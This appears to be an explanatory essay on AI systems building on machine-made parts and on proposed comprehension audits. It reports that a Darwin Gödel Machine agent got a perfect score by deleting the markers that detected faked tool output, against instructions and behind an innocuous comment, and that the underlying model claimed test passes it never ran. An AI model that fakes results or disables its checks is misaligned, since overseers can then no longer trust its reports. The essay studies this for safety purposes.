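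AlphaEvolve still depends on people who understand the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with it, reports that the experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to try about 2,500 designs for probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity. They first ran small searches, investigated why the results on held-out data lagged behind the scores, and then ran larger searches. But people can do this work on the problem and the evaluator without understanding the winning part.

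### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each new designer is a product of the search. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a program that gives the model tools, such as a file editor. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the resulting agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Low-scoring agents stay in the archive too, because a later improvement may start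 from one of them.

After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search and 30.7% on the full set, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. Most of the gain therefore remained on the full set, and the drop is what one would expect after picking the highest of many noisy scores, since a score on 50 tasks varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points.

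Two control runs suggest that the gains compounded. In one, the first agent, rather than its improved descendants, made all the changes, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, each agent could build only on the latest version, and one bad change held back everything after it.

But the most opaque component, the language model, never changed. It was Claude 3.5 Sonnet during self-modification, and the agents rewrote only the software around it. People also set fixed rules for choosing parent agents. Zhang and colleagues point out that newer models need less elaborate software on current coding benchmarks. Some machine-made parts may therefore disappear when a better model arrives, rather than accumulate.

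### The faked tool output

Zhang and colleagues noticed that when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given a very long text, it sometimes wrote out a command and its result without running the command. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none of them. This fault came from the underlying model, not from the agents' changes to their own code.

The researchers then asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix the problem. They had the agent's program add markers to its log whenever a tool really ran. If those markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model must have been imitating a tool. An agent scored up to one point for avoiding this and up to one more for using real tools throughout.

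Over 150 iterations, one agent reached 1.67 with changes that reduced the problem. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications by deleting the markers. The model could still fake its results, but the check could no longer detect it. The researchers had told agents to leave the markers alone, and had also hidden the checking code because agents cheated more often when they could see it.

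The change that broke the check is easy to read. A comment in the new code, "Use structured format instead of text markers", makes it sound like ordinary tidying, and a reviewer who read only the edited lines might well approve it. To reject it, the reviewer would have to know why the markers were there, and that knowledge is lost when nobody has to understand the previous step.

### How deep the chains go and how readable they stay

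The published chains of AI systems building on AI-made parts are short. One run produced 80 new agents in 80 iterations, but the lineages branched, so no agent had 80 generations of ancestors. In *AlphaEvolve*, the program that searched for better ways to multiply matrices went through 15 mutations.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes later systems of the same kind. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and its descendants, so an agent with a mediocre score can count as valuable if its descendants do well. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a task, instead of between rounds of testing. Faster and more frequent changes leave people less time to look at each one.

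Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic", but they don't measure whether this happened. The published code gives some idea. Over its 15 mutations, the AlphaEvolve program grew by 150 lines, and its tuning list grew from two settings to 13. A programmer can follow nearly all of it, and most additions have a comment that gives a purpose, such as adding noise "to help with exploration".

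But the comments aren't reliable. One describes starting with smaller random numbers, and the next describes increasing them slightly. The code below them multiplies the size by 0.2. Perhaps a later mutation raised an even smaller factor and added the second comment, but a reader can't tell from the final program.

Readable code can also contain unexplained numbers. Zhang and colleagues print two versions of an improved file editor that agents wrote. One replaces a given string with another and refuses if the string occurs more than once. Many later agents descend from this version. The other rejects an edit if the new file is less than 30% similar to the old one, or if its first or last three lines have changed too much. Anyone can see what the 30% threshold does, but the code contains no explanation of why that number was chosen. The rule about the first and last lines could block a sensible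 edit, such as adding a few lines at the top of a file, and an agent that inherited this editor would have the same flaw.

### What people at the laboratories report

AI companies already build on AI-made parts that are harder to inspect than a file editor. Toner and colleagues describe an employee of a leading company who used AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Companies also use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers during training. A grader's mistake can end up in the next model's weights, where nobody can find it by reading them.

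*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects figures and statements about this change. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the result. Anthropic rated the work itself, using its own models. The figure measures who did the work, and Bodkin and colleagues note that a person can approve a result without understanding it.

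Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, goes further. He writes that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to make model-driven work truly their own, and that he barely looks at raw code any more. A colleague who posts as roon says that people there now have to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest model, to read what another has written. He thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. These two men's remarks don't show how common the experience is, but both work where the change is happening, and neither remark makes their employer look good.

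Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organizations that develop AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%, to 2.83 times its earlier level. Human reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines fell to 46% of their earlier level for changes with no sign of AI use, and to 36% for changes with such signs. Multiplying 2.83 by 0.46 gives 1.3, so the total number of comments may have risen. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with a pooled average, but it suggests that comments became sparser because reviewers had nearly three times as much code to cover, not because they made less effort.

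The share of changes that got any human review stayed at about 80% where the researchers detected no AI use. For accounts that submit changes in bulk, it fell from about half to under 30%, or to around 40% when counting only projects that were active throughout. Public code may differ from code written inside a company, where people have other reasons to review it.

People may lose understanding even when they stay involved. Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomized experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, without being significantly faster on average. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) worries about the next stage, when people still approve each step but can no longer follow it. They might let the process continue because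 the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge who must decide on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk, and who might never go against the label.

Conitzer also doubts that being able to predict results is enough. He imagines an alien that can predict the outcome of any mechanics experiment but has no feel for how objects behave, and so never thinks of the wheel. People could be in the same position with a machine-made part. They might use a tested account of the part to predict where it will fail, yet be unable to think of the next design, so only machines could build on the part.

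### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues want companies to make human understanding a condition for continuing. In a comprehension audit, independent experts pick a piece of research or engineering, such as a change to a training recipe, and question the people responsible for it. The audit resembles a thesis defence held at short notice. The people being questioned may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to produce answers. At least one of them must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. The auditors check whether the team already understood the work when it approved it.

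The proposal asks for three levels of understanding. SwiGLU shows how they would apply to a human trick.

| Level | What it covers | What people must show | SwiGLU in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the code behaves, how the work was done | Thorough answers | Shazeer knew what the layer computes, which variants he tried and how he kept their sizes equal |
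| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of results | Good knowledge and proper care | He had measured how much scores vary between runs |
| Limited | Model internals, root causes of behaviour | No more than the industry generally understands | He could not say why it works, which is acceptable |

Shazeer would probably have passed the audit. An engineer who accepted the same formula from an agent, with the same score, would fail if nobody on the team knew what it computes or how the agent had tested it. The audit therefore allows unexplained tricks but requires knowledge of the design and the process behind it, which human designers normally had. In a long chain of machine-made parts, this would ensure that somebody had examined each audited part.

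The proposal also covers inherited parts, and lets auditors ask what a piece of work depends on. A team that extends the work of a colleague who has left must show within a set period that its members understand it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest two months for important systems. Agents are similar, since nobody can question an agent after its session ends. Whoever directed the agents and accepted their results remains accountable for the whole.

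A team that fails must stop developing the work. The company must also hold back every system that depends on it, including those for internal use, until the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Individuals face no punishment, because fear would encourage them to cram or cheat.

Lermen estimates that agents write far more than people can read, but auditors would only need to read a random sample. If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Like random checks of agents' records, these audits can reveal a widespread loss of understanding at a company, but they would probably miss a single dangerous part unless the auditors had another reason to pick it.

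No company has tried the method yet, and Bodkin and colleagues say the grading rules need testing in practice. They also expect auditors to face pressure to go easy on a company that pays them or gives them access. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but neither promise includes testing what employees understand. The lowest level of the standard is tied to what the industry generally understands, so it will fall if every company understands its models less each year.

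### Whether machine designers need readable parts

AI systems that design parts could also do much of the work of keeping them understandable. They can write documentation, run ablations and remove unnecessary code using far less compute than the search itself. After a search has tried thousands of programs, finding out which of 20 additions matter takes only 20 more runs. The Google researchers who found Lion used software to remove the statements that did nothing.

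An agent will do this consistently only if the score rewards it. The ablations in *AlphaEvolve* remove parts of the search system, such as its ability to build on earlier programs, rather than individual additions in the evolved program. A simple remedy would be to subtract a small penalty from a program's score for each line. If the penalty were 0.01 points, those 150 extra lines would have to add at least 1.5 points to be worth keeping. But counting lines also rewards dense code that is hard to read, so a better measure might be how well a second agent, or a person, can predict what the program does.

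A more optimistic reply is that the search will favour readable parts by itself, because they are easier for machines to build on too. Some evidence supports this, since machine designers do use written information. AlphaEvolve did worse when researchers removed the written background on the problem from its prompts, and the Carnegie Mellon agents found far fewer improvements without the shared record of earlier trials. The simple text-replacement editor also had many descendants, as this reply would predict, but one lineage in one run is weak evidence.

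Companies have their own reasons to prefer readable parts. For assigning jobs to machines in its data centres, Google chose a formula from AlphaEvolve over a trained network, because it performed better and was easier to interpret and debug. If a job needs a share c of a machine's free processing power and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

A machine where both shares are 0.5 scores −3, while one where they are 0.8 and 0.2 scores −5.25. The formula therefore gives lower scores to machines where a job would use up one resource and strand the other. It also favours machines with plenty of spare room. Many packing methods favour the tightest fit, and the formula doesn't show why the opposite works better here. Even so, Google's engineers can read the formula, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

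The FlashAttention result is evidence against the optimistic reply. AlphaEvolve made that routine much faster by editing code in a form that human engineers normally leave alone, so a machine can improve a part even when people find it hard to work on. Researchers could test this directly by giving agents two versions of the same part, one with clear names and comments and one without them, and comparing how much the agents improve each. If the agents did equally well with both, the search itself would not keep parts readable, and people would have to require readability.
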